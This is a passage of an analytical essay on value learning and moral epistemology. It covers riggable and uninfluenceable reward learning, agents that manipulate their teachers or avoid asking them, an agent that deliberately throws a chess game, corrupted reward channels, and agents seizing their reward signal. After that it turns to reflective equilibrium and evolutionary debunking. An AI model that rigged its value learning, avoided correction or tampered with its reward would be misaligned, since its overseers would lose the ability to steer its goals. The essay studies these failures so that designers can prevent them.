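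Tarsney's candidate is the principle of choosing the act with the highest expected value, averaged over the moral views the person finds credible. Dewey built this step into his formula. On Tarsney's proposal, doubts about whether cruelty is wrong should affect what someone does, but doubts about whether to average should not. He answers the objection that this stopping point is arbitrary by arguing that rational action consists in responding well to one's beliefs about the reasons for and against each option. The belief that cruelty is wrong concerns such a reason, whereas a belief about how to be rational doesn't. The distinction is principled, but anyone who favours the cautious principle will deny that averaging is the only way to respond well.

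Risberg doubts that any principle of this kind could settle the matter. He discusses a case from Michael Zimmerman in which Jill, a doctor, must choose one of three drugs. Drug A would be best for her patient, but she believes B would be, and her evidence favours C. A well-informed friend tells her she ought to give A in one sense of "ought", B in another and C in a third. Jill still wants to know which sense to act on. If the friend only describes the three senses, for example by saying which one people usually follow, he hasn't addressed her question. If he says which one she ought to follow, she can ask which sense of "ought" he means.

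Risberg concludes that Jill's remaining question has no true answer. She can know every fact about what she ought to do, in every sense of "ought", and still have to decide, which she does by forming an intention. If he is right, a designer who makes an agent average over utility functions has made a decision on the agent's behalf, rather than a guess that the agent could later check against evidence.

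## When the agent can influence the evidence it learns from

In the examples so far, advisers spoke and the agent interpreted what they said. But an agent that acts while it is still learning also decides whether, when and whom to ask. If the answer will change what the agent is trying to achieve, the agent may choose its questions to get particular answers.

### Choosing a teacher by the answer

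In the simplest case, from Yudkowsky's LessWrong page, a future signal determines which of two utility functions the agent maximises. Under the agent's instructions, the signal only switches between the functions and isn't evidence about anything. The agent therefore picks the function that is easier to satisfy, much as a student might sit the easier of two exams if either would earn the same degree.

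An agent that can't alter the signal still has this incentive if it can choose the signal's source. Suppose value A is easy to satisfy, so an agent with this value will score 10 points, while value B is hard, so an agent with that value will score 1. Source M endorses A with probability 0.9, and source F endorses A with probability 0.1. The agent adopts whichever value its source endorses. Asking M gives an expected score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, and asking F gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The agent will ask M, and would give up as much as 7.2 points to ask M instead of F, even if M knows nothing about values. Dewey's formula doesn't prevent this by itself, because it scores each history by the utility functions that history supports.

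An agent that treated the answers as evidence about a fixed fact would behave differently. Suppose it thinks A and B are equally likely to be the right value. M endorses A every time if A is right and 80% of the time if B is right. F has the opposite bias. Overall, M still endorses A 90% of the time and F 10% of the time. Pursuing A earns 10 points if A is right, pursuing B earns 1 point if B is right, and pursuing the wrong value earns nothing.

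| Answer | Chance of this answer from this source | Score if the agent adopts the answer | Probability that A is right, if the agent treats the answer as evidence | Best expected score on that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M endorses A | 0.9 | 10 | 0.56 | 5.56 |
| M endorses B | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F endorses A | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| F endorses B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.44 | 4.44 |

Without asking anyone, this agent would pursue A and expect 5 points. Asking F is also worth 5, because the agent would pursue A whatever F said. Asking M is worth 5.1, because in the rare cases when M endorses B, the agent can be sure that B is right. So it still prefers M, but only by 0.1 points, and only because M's answer might stop it from making a mistake. But to reason like this, it needs to know how each source is biased, which the first agent did not.

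### Armstrong's condition

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an agent could steer its teachers without lying to them. It could ask people certain questions when they are tired, or ask leading questions. If it has to generalise from simple examples, it could choose ones that lead to the conclusion it wants. People judge pulling a lever to divert a train towards one person differently from pushing that person in front of it, so the agent could ask about whichever version is likely to get the answer it wants.

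His main example is an agent that thinks it equally likely that its purpose is to bake cakes or to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and before acting it can ask its programmer which is right. Suppose it judges its future actions by its present, evenly divided values. If the programmer says "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If she says "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. So asking is worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

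Part of the remedy is to make the agent judge each future action by the values it will have at that point. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the agent asks. But if it has already worked out that the programmer will say "cake", asking is worth only 1, and the agent again prefers not to ask. Its values remain evenly divided until it hears the answer, even though it can predict what the answer will be, so it does better by not asking.

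If you know that tomorrow's newspaper will convince you that it rained in Lima, you should believe it today. Armstrong requires the same of values and calls the principle "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever action the agent takes, the probability it expects to give each utility function afterwards must equal the probability it gives that function now. Under this principle, an agent that knew the programmer would say "cake" would already be certain that cake was right, and would gain nothing by avoiding her.

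Even this is not enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier. A reliable source offers to tell it that the right option is the harder one. Cake and death remain equally likely to be right, so the principle holds. Yet the agent expects 1.5 if it never hears this, because it will make three of the easier thing and half-value them. It expects only 1 if it does hear it. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition to cover every further fact h and every action a:

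E[ P(U is right | h, a) ] = P(U is right | h)

An agent that satisfies this condition and can predict the source's message would already believe that if deaths were easy to cause, causing them would be wrong. It therefore could not avoid that belief by refusing to listen.

Armstrong is unsure how to build such an agent, and suspects that the strengthened condition may be too strong to be useful. He offers a cruder alternative: compensating the agent whenever its values change. Suppose it expects 10 points from continuing to pursue A and would expect 1 from pursuing B. If it has to switch, the program subtracts 1 from its score and adds 10, so its expected total stays at 10 and it has no reason to seek or prevent the switch. But the agent will also sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and it may have no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values. The designer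 still has to specify which value changes to compensate, and therefore which feedback is what the AI researcher Abram Demski calls "legitimate".

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) turn these ideas into a general theory. They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) it assigns to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. In the two-source example, this probability is 1 for whichever value the source endorsed.

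A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if its conclusions come only from learning facts about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule P(R | μ), which gives the probability of each reward function in each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments. The agent's actions affect what it finds out about μ, but not μ itself, so they can't change which reward function is correct.

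A process is *riggable* if the agent can shift its expected conclusion by choosing what to do. The expected conclusion is the average of the reward functions, weighted by the agent's chance of ending up with each. A process is *unriggable* if this average is the same whatever policy the agent follows, both at the start and from every later point in the history. In the two-source example, asking M gives an average of 0.9 A + 0.1 B, and asking F gives 0.1 A + 0.9 B, so the process is riggable.

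Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the two properties with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking earns 10 and medicine earns 1. If the child knows that the parents agree, but not which career they favour, the process is uninfluenceable, because either parent would give the same answer. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

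Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Each career then has a probability of one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, while a child who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is. No rule P(R | μ) can produce both conclusions, because the same environment would have to make both careers right.

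An agent can exploit this gap. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and throws the game.

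A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse than another by every reward function it might learn, which Armstrong and colleagues call sacrificing reward with certainty. Suppose the child, who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that scores 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father scores 1. Yet asking the father would have been better by either standard, scoring 10 rather than 9 by the banker's and 1 rather than 0 by the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. For any riggable process, we can replace the reward functions with others, while keeping the structure of the learning process, so that the best policy does.

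They also prove a partial converse to the claim that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable. If the set of possible environments is rich enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected conclusions, and therefore the same best behaviour. In the example of the child with two independent parents, if the parents would disagree, the counterpart's reward function is half the banker's reward plus half the doctor's. If both would say "banker", it is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. When the mother is asked and says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the expected reward function is the average of these two, which is the banker's reward.

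The theorem also applies to the chess player, so there is an uninfluenceable process under which losing on purpose is the best policy. Uninfluenceability guarantees only that the agent is learning about something it can't change, which may not be worth caring about. An agent with a fixed certainty that misery is good would meet the definition.

### The counterfactual repair

Armstrong and colleagues show how to turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write that reward function itself. If we instead tell it to maximise whatever *would have been* in the envelope had we never switched it on, it can still write a note, but the note is not evidence of what would have been there.

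In general, the designer picks a default policy, and the agent works out what it would have learned by following that policy. In the two-source example, the default might be to ask M. The right value would then be the one M would have endorsed, so the agent would gain nothing by avoiding M or arranging a more convenient answer.

The researchers tested the repair in a simulation of the parent example on a four-by-three grid. The agent started with money one square to its north, a stethoscope one square to its south, the father one square to its west and the mother two squares to its east. Collecting the money earned 10 under the banker's reward function, collecting the stethoscope earned 1 under the doctor's, and every move, including the last, subtracted 0.1 under both. An ordinary agent considered the two careers equally likely to be right until it asked a parent, then accepted the first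 answer. The repaired agent had "go to the mother" as its default, so it took the right career to be whichever one she would name.

| What the agent knows in advance | What the ordinary agent does | Its score as it counts it | Its score by the mother's answer | Repaired agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
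| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but it has to walk over and hear her say it before the answer counts. In the second row, it knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, so it avoids them both and pursues money instead. The repaired agent acts on what it already knows in both cases.

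But the repaired agent looks better partly because of how the researchers scored it. They stipulated that the mother's answer was correct, then gave the repaired agent a default policy of asking her. If they had used the father as both the default and the standard, the right career in the first row would have been medicine. Both versions of the agent are uninfluenceable, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. The designer has to decide which parent is the better guide to careers, and that decision is a normative assumption.

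### What the designer has to fix in advance

In the formula for uninfluenceable learning, experience can change P(μ | h), the agent's view of the facts, but not P(R | μ), which links the facts to values. If experience could change that link, the agent might be able to choose experiences that made the link convenient. So the safeguard needs a fixed prior that connects every possible state of the world to what would be valuable in that state.

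This is the original specification problem again. P(R | μ) and a prior over environments together determine how probable each observation is under each reward function, which is what an interpretation rule specifies. Making the agent uncertain about the link would not avoid the problem, because several possible links with fixed weights average to a single link, just as a hierarchical prior reduces to a single prior. The designer can give the link a modest form, such as "the right values are those these people would endorse after a month's discussion", and leave the agent to find out the rest, but she still has to choose the people and how long they discuss.

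Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers of unriggable and uninfluenceable processes must therefore settle a great deal rigorously in advance. But people usually want to modify a learning process when they discover that they designed it badly. The owner of the marsh could not add the forgotten birds to an uninfluenceable agent's values unless its fixed link already made her later objections relevant. Armstrong and colleagues hope for compromises that are almost unriggable and easier to change, but leave these to further research.

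They also admit that a fully specified process might require solving the *symbol grounding problem*, which is how to connect a program's symbols to the things they stand for. If the agent learns by asking a parent, someone has to define "asking" and "parent", a task they call far beyond the scope of their paper. Without good definitions, the agent might count playing an old recording of the mother's voice as asking her. They also mention an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password. Because it is rewarded when the user enters the password correctly, it has an incentive to tell the user the password first.

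Other theoretical work starts after this choice has been made. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, distinguishes a designer's true reward function, which the agent doesn't know, from a proxy that the agent optimises because the true one is too complex to write down. It assumes that, given the true reward function, the proxy is independent of the environment. That assumption fails for an agent that chooses between M and F, because the value it ends up with depends on how its sources answer, even when the truth about values stays the same.

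### Corrupted reward signals

Evidence can also mislead an agent that has not tried to influence it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a household robot that steps into the shower, where water short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. Their model gives each state a true reward between 0 and 1 and a *corruption function*, which turns that reward into the one the agent observes. In the shower, the corruption function returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

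If the corruption could take any form, the agent can learn nothing about the true rewards. For any assignment of true rewards, there is a reversed one in which a state worth r is worth 1 − r, and some corruption function makes the agent's observations the same under both. The agent therefore behaves identically in both cases, but its true rewards in the two cases add up to 1 at every step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. The regret theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann applied to human behaviour comes from this argument. Without further assumptions, the robot has as much reason to suspect the reward it gets for baking cakes as the reward it gets in the shower.

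An agent can still do badly when most readings are accurate. Everitt and colleagues show this in a much easier world, where the agent can go anywhere and stay there, most places are good, and at most two readings are false. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward. With 100 places, either agent can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 at every step. Even after the second agent has visited every place and ranked one highest, its readings are also compatible with a world in which that place is the worst and the place with the lowest reading is the best. This is a worst case, and an agent with a good prior would rarely meet it. But the result shows that treating rewards as evidence doesn't make an agent safe if it can't tell from the evidence which readings are false.

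It helps if the agent can learn about a place from somewhere else. A robot that relies only on its sensor while in the shower can't check whether the reading is right, but it could also ask someone in the kitchen about the shower. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback. They prove that if at most q locations give false readings, an agent can learn all the true rewards when it can observe each place either from a location known to be reliable or from more than 2q locations. If q is 3, for instance, seven locations are enough, because at least four of them will give the true reward.

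Stories can meet this condition because people can tell them almost anywhere about almost anything. Careful human evaluations in a secure laboratory can also meet it, but watching people act may not. In one of the paper's examples, a robot in an assistance game misperceives its supervisor's actions in one of two places and concludes that she prefers to be there. It then stays there, and the other place would have offered no evidence about her preference anyway.

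The theorem holds only if the designer knows which location is reliable, or how many locations might be unreliable. It also assumes that the errors depend on where the agent is. If every storyteller shares a prejudice, the agent will hear it at all seven locations, and the majority will be wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that without their assumption, an agent can't tell a world with no corruption from one in which all the readings are corrupt in a consistent way. In the same way, the agent that consulted a school of advisers couldn't tell whether the school was reliable or inverted.

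An agent that can't identify the false readings can still limit the damage by *quantilising*, which here means choosing at random among the places with high readings instead of going to the highest. If at most 0.1% of places have false readings and good places are common, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step. The designer still needs to estimate how common false readings are to set the threshold for a high reading.

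### When the reward itself might be the goal

Suppose people send an agent a large reward whenever the marsh is healthy. The agent could conclude that they want a healthy marsh and are using the reward to tell it so. It could also conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfies them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations, and find that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". No observation can refute the second conclusion, because whenever a reward arrives, one has also been sent.

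An experiment wouldn't necessarily help. If the agent took control of the equipment and sent itself a large reward while the marsh dried out, the second hypothesis would predict what it observed. The first would fit that observation only if it included an exception for tampering. With that exception, both hypotheses fit all the data, so the agent has to rely on the probabilities it started with.

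Those probabilities can matter less than the stakes. Suppose looking after the marsh is worth 5 on either hypothesis, while seizing the signal is worth 10 if the goal is the reward and 0 if the goal is the marsh. The agent will seize the signal if it gives the reward hypothesis a probability above one half. If seizing the signal secured rewards for long enough to be worth 500 instead of 10, a probability above 1% would be enough.

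The paper's authors concluded in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. This conclusion goes well beyond the claim about ambiguity and needs further assumptions. One of them, listed in Towards AI's blog summary of the argument, *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game it can win. According to the same summary, an assumption about what the agent can do fails for simple systems with restricted actions. For example, a program that can only choose chess moves may have no move that gives it control of its reward.

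The argument also depends on the agent's prior. If the agent began with a probability of one in 10,000 that the reward was the goal, seizing a signal worth 500 would have an expected value of only 0.05, so it would look after the marsh instead. But to give the agent that prior, a designer would have to describe, in terms the program could use, a healthy marsh and the difference between a report and what it reports. Cohen and colleagues discuss several other remedies, including short-sighted agents, imitation of people and quantilising, and raise concerns about them.

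People also dispute whether trained systems pursue reward at all, a question that comes up in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. Training with rewards strengthens whatever behaviour preceded them, and a system trained this way might come to care about marshes, or about nothing in particular, without ever forming a hypothesis about its reward. If so, the argument may not apply to many systems trained with rewards. The objection is weaker for a value learner, because its designer built it to treat its observations as evidence about its goal.

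## How moral philosophy justifies its starting judgements

Every design so far requires someone to choose a premise that the agent does not learn, such as which parent to consult or how many storytellers might be wrong. Moral philosophers have the same problem, because they reason from judgements like "cruelty is wrong" and have to explain what entitles them to start there.

### Starting from cases or from a method

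In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982, first published 1973) borrows a comparison from Descartes. Our beliefs are like a pile of apples in which the bad ones spoil the rest, so we want to throw the bad ones out. Apples are easy to sort because we know how a good one looks and tastes, but to sort beliefs we need a method, and the method may itself be bad. We could test it by checking whether it picks out the good beliefs, but we would have to know already which beliefs were good, and then we wouldn't need the method.

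Chisholm separates the question of what we know from the question of how we decide whether we know it. Sceptics hold that we must answer each question before we can answer the other, so we can answer neither and should suspend belief. *Methodists* start with a way of deciding and use it to work out what they know, while *particularists* start with things they know and use them to work out a way of deciding.

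John Locke was a methodist in this sense. He held that a belief is credible only if it is suitably related to sense experience, but never explained how he had arrived at that test. Chisholm objects that such a starting point is sweeping and arbitrary. He adds that the test rejects good beliefs along with bad ones, because David Hume, who applied it strictly, was left with almost no knowledge beyond his own sensations. Chisholm prefers the attitude of G. E. Moore, who would hold up his hand and say that if a theory implies he can't know it is a hand, the theory should be rejected.

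In ethics, a methodist might start from the principle that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, and accept whatever follows from it. A particularist might start from the judgement that torturing someone for fun is wrong, and reject any principle that permits it. Among designers of value learners, one who installs the Boltzmann formula starts from a method, while one whose agent tests its advisers by their verdicts on torture starts from a case.

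Chisholm admits that none of this would move a sceptic or a methodist. He writes that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question", whichever of the three positions we take. In favour of his own, he says that we do know many things. This is fairly persuasive about whether we have hands, which hardly anyone doubts, but less so about ethics, where people disagree about which judgements are obvious.

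### Why moral learning needs a moral premise

Hume also complained that writers on morality move from claims about what *is* to claims about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Philosophers usually take him to mean that no set of non-moral facts logically entails a moral conclusion. That alone would not stop an agent from learning about morality, because evidence can make a conclusion more probable without entailing it, as smoke does for fire.

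The gap does stop all learning if the agent's prior makes moral claims independent of everything else. Let M be a moral claim, and suppose that for every statement E about non-moral facts,

P(E | M) = P(E)

Then by Bayes' rule,

P(M | E) = P(E | M) × P(M) ÷ P(E) = P(M)

Unless the agent's prior connects the moral claim M to some of the facts it could discover, no evidence E can change its confidence in M, even if E is a brain scan or a record of every moral verdict anyone has ever given. That connection amounts to a premise about morality or about people's ability to recognise it.

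Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to angling being wrong and 0.4 to fish feeling pain. If it treats the two claims as independent in its prior, learning that fish feel pain leaves the 0.3 unchanged. A second agent also assigns 0.4 to fish feeling pain, but it assigns 0.6 to angling being wrong if they do and 0.1 if they don't. Its initial probability that angling is wrong is also 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, but learning that fish feel pain raises it to 0.6.

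The second agent's reasoning depends on the moral premise that pain counts against angling, but it is not circular. Someone who accepts the premise could still conclude that angling is fine if fish turned out to feel nothing. The reasoning would be circular only if the agent's sole reason for the premise were a prior conviction that angling is wrong. Astronomy also needs a premise about evidence, that past sunrises bear on future ones. An agent that gives each sunrise a probability of one half, whatever happened on earlier days, will still give the next one a probability of one half after a million sunrises. Few people would say that relying on this premise makes astronomers' reasoning circular.

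The argument shows only that moral learning needs a premise, not that it is circular. Choosing the premise is still harder in ethics than in empirical prediction. A prior that connects past and future sunrises has so far predicted better than one that doesn't, but the two agents above make the same predictions about fish, so we can't choose between them that way.

Most philosophers accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. But this doesn't tell an agent which way moral claims depend on other facts. Suppose the agent is certain that whether angling is wrong depends entirely on whether fish feel pain. It gives equal weight to the theory that angling is wrong only if they do and the theory that it is wrong only if they don't. The agent will then give angling a 0.5 probability of being wrong, both before and after it learns whether fish feel pain. No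 fact about fish refutes the second theory, although it is absurd.

### Whether people can observe that an act is wrong

In a well-known argument, Gilbert Harman concludes that observation can't support moral beliefs as it supports scientific ones, because we don't need moral facts to explain what people observe. *Reply to Harman* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, gives his examples. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has just gone by, the best explanation of her thought includes a proton. Suppose you see some hoodlums burning a cat and think "that's wrong!" Harman would explain your thought by your existing belief that cruelty to animals is wrong, without adding that it really is wrong. In terms of likelihoods, his claim is that once we know about your upbringing, your horror is just as probable if the act is permissible as if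 it is wrong.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that Harman had not shown that you would have thought the act wrong even if it weren't. For the act not to have been wrong, something else about it would have had to be different. If the cat had been a toy, for example, you would not have been horrified. Sturgeon also thought that moral facts help to explain what people do. In an example from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), Hitler instigated the Holocaust because he was morally depraved. Harman could say that Hitler's beliefs and desires explain what he did, whether or not they were depraved. Sturgeon answers that Hitler was depraved because he had those beliefs and desires, so the moral and psychological explanations can't be separated.

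Sturgeon's argument relies on a moral theory. To imagine the act not being wrong, we replace the cat with a toy, because we assume that the cat's suffering makes burning it wrong. Sturgeon conceded that a false moral theory could mislead us, but said that a false scientific theory could too. The comparison is fair, since the physicist relies on a lot of physics when she sees a proton in a streak of vapour. But someone with terrible values could use the same argument. A man who thinks burning cats is admirable can say that he admires it because it is admirable, and that he wouldn't have admired burning a toy. If Sturgeon is right, an agent with a roughly correct moral theory can learn more from people's reactions, but it still needs a source for that theory.

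### Reflective equilibrium, step by step

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls described a method in which moral principles and judgements about particular cases can each be revised to fit the other. The goal is a state in which they agree, which he called reflective equilibrium.

A person begins with the moral judgements she actually holds, whether about single cases or more general. She sets aside those with an obvious risk of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* lists judgements that change over time, that she has little confidence in, or that she formed while distraught. The rest are her *considered judgements*, and she looks for principles that account for them. According to the same article, principles always cover more than one case, and they are candidate descriptions of the moral outlook that her judgements express.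 When a principle and a judgement conflict, she can revise either.

Suppose a nurse starts with three judgements about medicine and tries two principles.

| Her judgement | "Make no decision for a patient without her consent" | "Make no decision for a patient that she would reject if she could decide" |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon may not operate on a conscious adult who refuses | Agrees | Agrees |
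| A surgeon may operate on an unconscious crash victim | Conflicts | Agrees |
| A doctor may hide a fatal diagnosis from a patient who has always said she would want to know | Conflicts | Conflicts |

She tries the principle about consent first. It would forbid emergency surgery on the crash victim, and she is far more confident that the surgery is right than that the principle is. So she changes the principle to the one in the last column, which permits the surgery because nearly everyone would want it.

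The new principle still conflicts with her judgement about the hidden diagnosis, so this time she reconsiders the judgement. She was never as sure of it as she was about the crash victim, and she notices that silence also spares the doctor an unpleasant conversation, which may be why it seemed acceptable. She gives up the judgement, having now used one judgement to correct a principle and the corrected principle to reject another judgement.

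Norman Daniels developed a *wide* version of reflective equilibrium, in which a person also considers rival principles and background theories about people and society. For example, she might learn that patients who aren't told the truth usually guess it and become more frightened. This would count against hiding a diagnosis even if she had never thought of a principle about consent.

Daniels explains in his older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that an acceptable equilibrium requires more than consistency among a person's beliefs. Some of the beliefs must also support or explain others. The person reaches equilibrium when she is no longer inclined to revise anything, but it may not last, because she may later think of something new.

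### Whether coherence adds any credibility

The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that making people's moral judgements fit together only rearranges the prejudices they started with. If the initial judgements have no credibility, it is hard to see how coherence could give them any, since a well-plotted novel is also coherent but is still fiction.

Suppose the nurse gives a principle a probability of 0.5, and then finds that three of her considered judgements favour it. If each judgement has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the probability of the principle rises to 0.6³ ÷ (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.77. Ten such judgements would raise it to 0.98. If each judgement has only a 50% chance of being right, the probability stays at 0.5 however many agree, and if each has a 40% chance, three that agree lower it to 0.23.

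Brandt is therefore right that coherence can't produce credibility from nothing, but it can add a great deal to judgements that already have a little credibility. Agreement among judgements that the nurse absorbed from one teacher would add less than agreement among independent ones, as with advisers from the same school.

Defenders of the method then have to explain why considered judgements have any credibility. Daniels replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, unlike some of their opponents, they don't need a controversial story about a special class of directly justified beliefs. They can give some beliefs more initial weight than others and still leave all of them open to revision. But if the calculation above is right, the beliefs need some initial credibility, and giving them weight doesn't show that they have it.

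Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that any justification of a moral principle has to appeal to human judgement in some form. Deriving moral principles from morally neutral facts would avoid this, but Knight holds that no such derivation is possible.

Peter Singer objected that if a moral theory follows from self-evident propositions, it must be true, however many of our intuitions it contradicts (summarised in Edward 2023). That is correct if the propositions really are self-evident. But someone has to judge that they are, and people disagree about this as they do about particular cases. So Singer's approach also relies on judgement, trusting a few general judgements and ignoring the rest.

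Knight's reply is good against anyone who claims to do without moral judgement, but a source can be inaccurate even when we have no alternative to it. Wei Dai has raised a related worry that people who start with different intuitions may end up with different principles.

### The evolutionary challenge and a reply

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives a reason to doubt that moral intuitions have any initial credibility. Most people think they should look after their children and return favours. Creatures inclined to do these things tended to leave more descendants, so natural selection would have favoured the inclinations whether or not the judgements were true.

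Street aims this argument at realists, who hold that some things are valuable independently of what anyone thinks or wants. She asks how evolution's influence on our judgements relates to these independent truths. If there is no relation, our judgements could match the truths only by luck, just as a boat steered by wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. If realists say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths, they are making a scientific claim, and Street thinks it is a bad one because there is a simpler explanation. Caring for children helps them survive, which is enough to explain why parents value it without assuming that they detected a moral truth.

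She concludes that realism is false and that value depends on our attitudes. On that view, evolution helped to determine what is valuable for us, so it can't have led us away from an independent truth. The challenge is therefore much less serious for an agent that only has to learn what people value than for one that has to learn what is right regardless of what people think.

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova replies for the realist that we need some idea of what is morally true to tell whether evolution has pushed our moral beliefs away from the truth. Similarly, we need some idea where Bermuda is to tell whether the wind has blown a ship bound for it off course. If survival and caring for children are good, selection may have pushed us in roughly the right direction. But Street's challenge requires us to set aside all our moral beliefs while we assess their reliability, which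 leaves us with no standard for judging evolution's effects.

Street could answer that she only needs to show that we have no independent reason to think our moral beliefs are right, not that those beliefs are mistaken. Vavova thinks this standard is too strict. We have no independent reason to trust our senses either, since every check on them uses the senses. Anyone who gave up all beliefs that fail this standard would also have to give up the evolutionary biology that Street's argument relies on.

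Vavova's reply removes a reason to think moral beliefs are unreliable without giving a reason to think they are reliable, and it leaves room for narrower challenges. For example, someone confident that a stranger's pain matters as much as a neighbour's could learn that evolution made people care less about strangers, and then discount that tendency. She can identify it as a distortion because she still relies on one of her moral beliefs to judge it.

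In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments also affect the main technical approaches to aligning AI with human values. They favour a "parliamentary" approach, named for the idea of giving several moral views a say in each decision.

### Checking one's reasoning with the same reasoning

Vavova's comparison with the senses again raises the problem of epistemic circularity, the use of a source to confirm its own reliability. Alston argues for tolerating it in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). A woman who sees a goldfinch outside her window can be justified in believing that it is there without first having an argument that her eyes are reliable. She is justified if her belief comes from her experience in the right way and she has no particular reason for doubt. She can then use many such beliefs as premises in an argument that her eyes are reliable.

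Alston grants that this won't persuade someone who genuinely doubts the senses, because that person won't accept the premises. He also says that no one can have an argument for every premise they use, and for every premise of those arguments. If the woman tried to provide them all, her defence of the senses would soon need the premise that she is justified in trusting them, which is what she set out to prove. Alston compares this to tying something down with a rope. We can tie down any belief as tightly as we like, but we can't also tie down the rope, the rope that holds that rope, and so on.

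Yudkowsky reaches a similar position by asking what he should do. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he asks why he expects the sun to rise tomorrow. He could appeal to its having risen before, then to the laws of physics, and then to Occam's razor. But he trusts the razor because it has worked in the past, which raises the original question again. He concludes that he has to examine his mind with that same mind, since he has no other, and that he should use all of it, including whatever he has learned about how minds go wrong. Alston explains how someone reasoning in a circle could be justified, and Yudkowsky explains why she should keep reasoning anyway, but neither account gives a designer a way to tell a good circle from a bad one.

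David James Barnett denies that circularity is the real problem when Roxanne uses her fuel gauge's own readings to confirm that it is reliable. He thinks she had no justification for believing the gauge reliable to begin with, so she shouldn't have relied on it for anything, even to tell how much fuel she had. If he is right, which sources a person may trust at the start matters much more than whether her later reasoning is circular.

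Some circular checks can still expose a mistake. The agent that graded its adviser by her own verdicts could not have found one. But suppose it assumes that she is right 90% of the time and that her errors are independent, then asks her a hundred questions twice, in different words. She should contradict herself on about 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of them. If she contradicts herself on 40, the agent can tell from only her answers and its own assumptions about them that at least one of those assumptions is almost certainly wrong.

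The agent can estimate an adviser's reliability from how often she contradicts herself, but a contradiction rate of 40% fits an adviser who is right 72% of the time and one who is right 28% of the time equally well. An adviser who is always wrong never contradicts herself, so the check misses errors that are perfectly consistent.

Passing its own test is also not enough to justify a method, even if the method could have failed. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who expect whatever has happened most often to stop happening. When someone asks why they keep using a method that always fails, they reply that it has never worked before. By their standard, this is a good reason to expect it to work next time, and if it had always worked, they would have had to give it up. Our own method of expecting the future to resemble the past also passes a test it could have failed. It has mostly worked, which by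 its own standard is a reason to keep using it, but if it had mostly failed, the same standard would have been a reason to give it up.

Moral reflection has this limitation too. The nurse found a mistake because two of her convictions conflicted. A man who thinks that only his family's interests matter, and who applies this to every case without discomfort, will find nothing to revise. Reflection can help him only if he has another conviction that conflicts with this one, for example if he feels sympathy for a stranger and can't explain it away.

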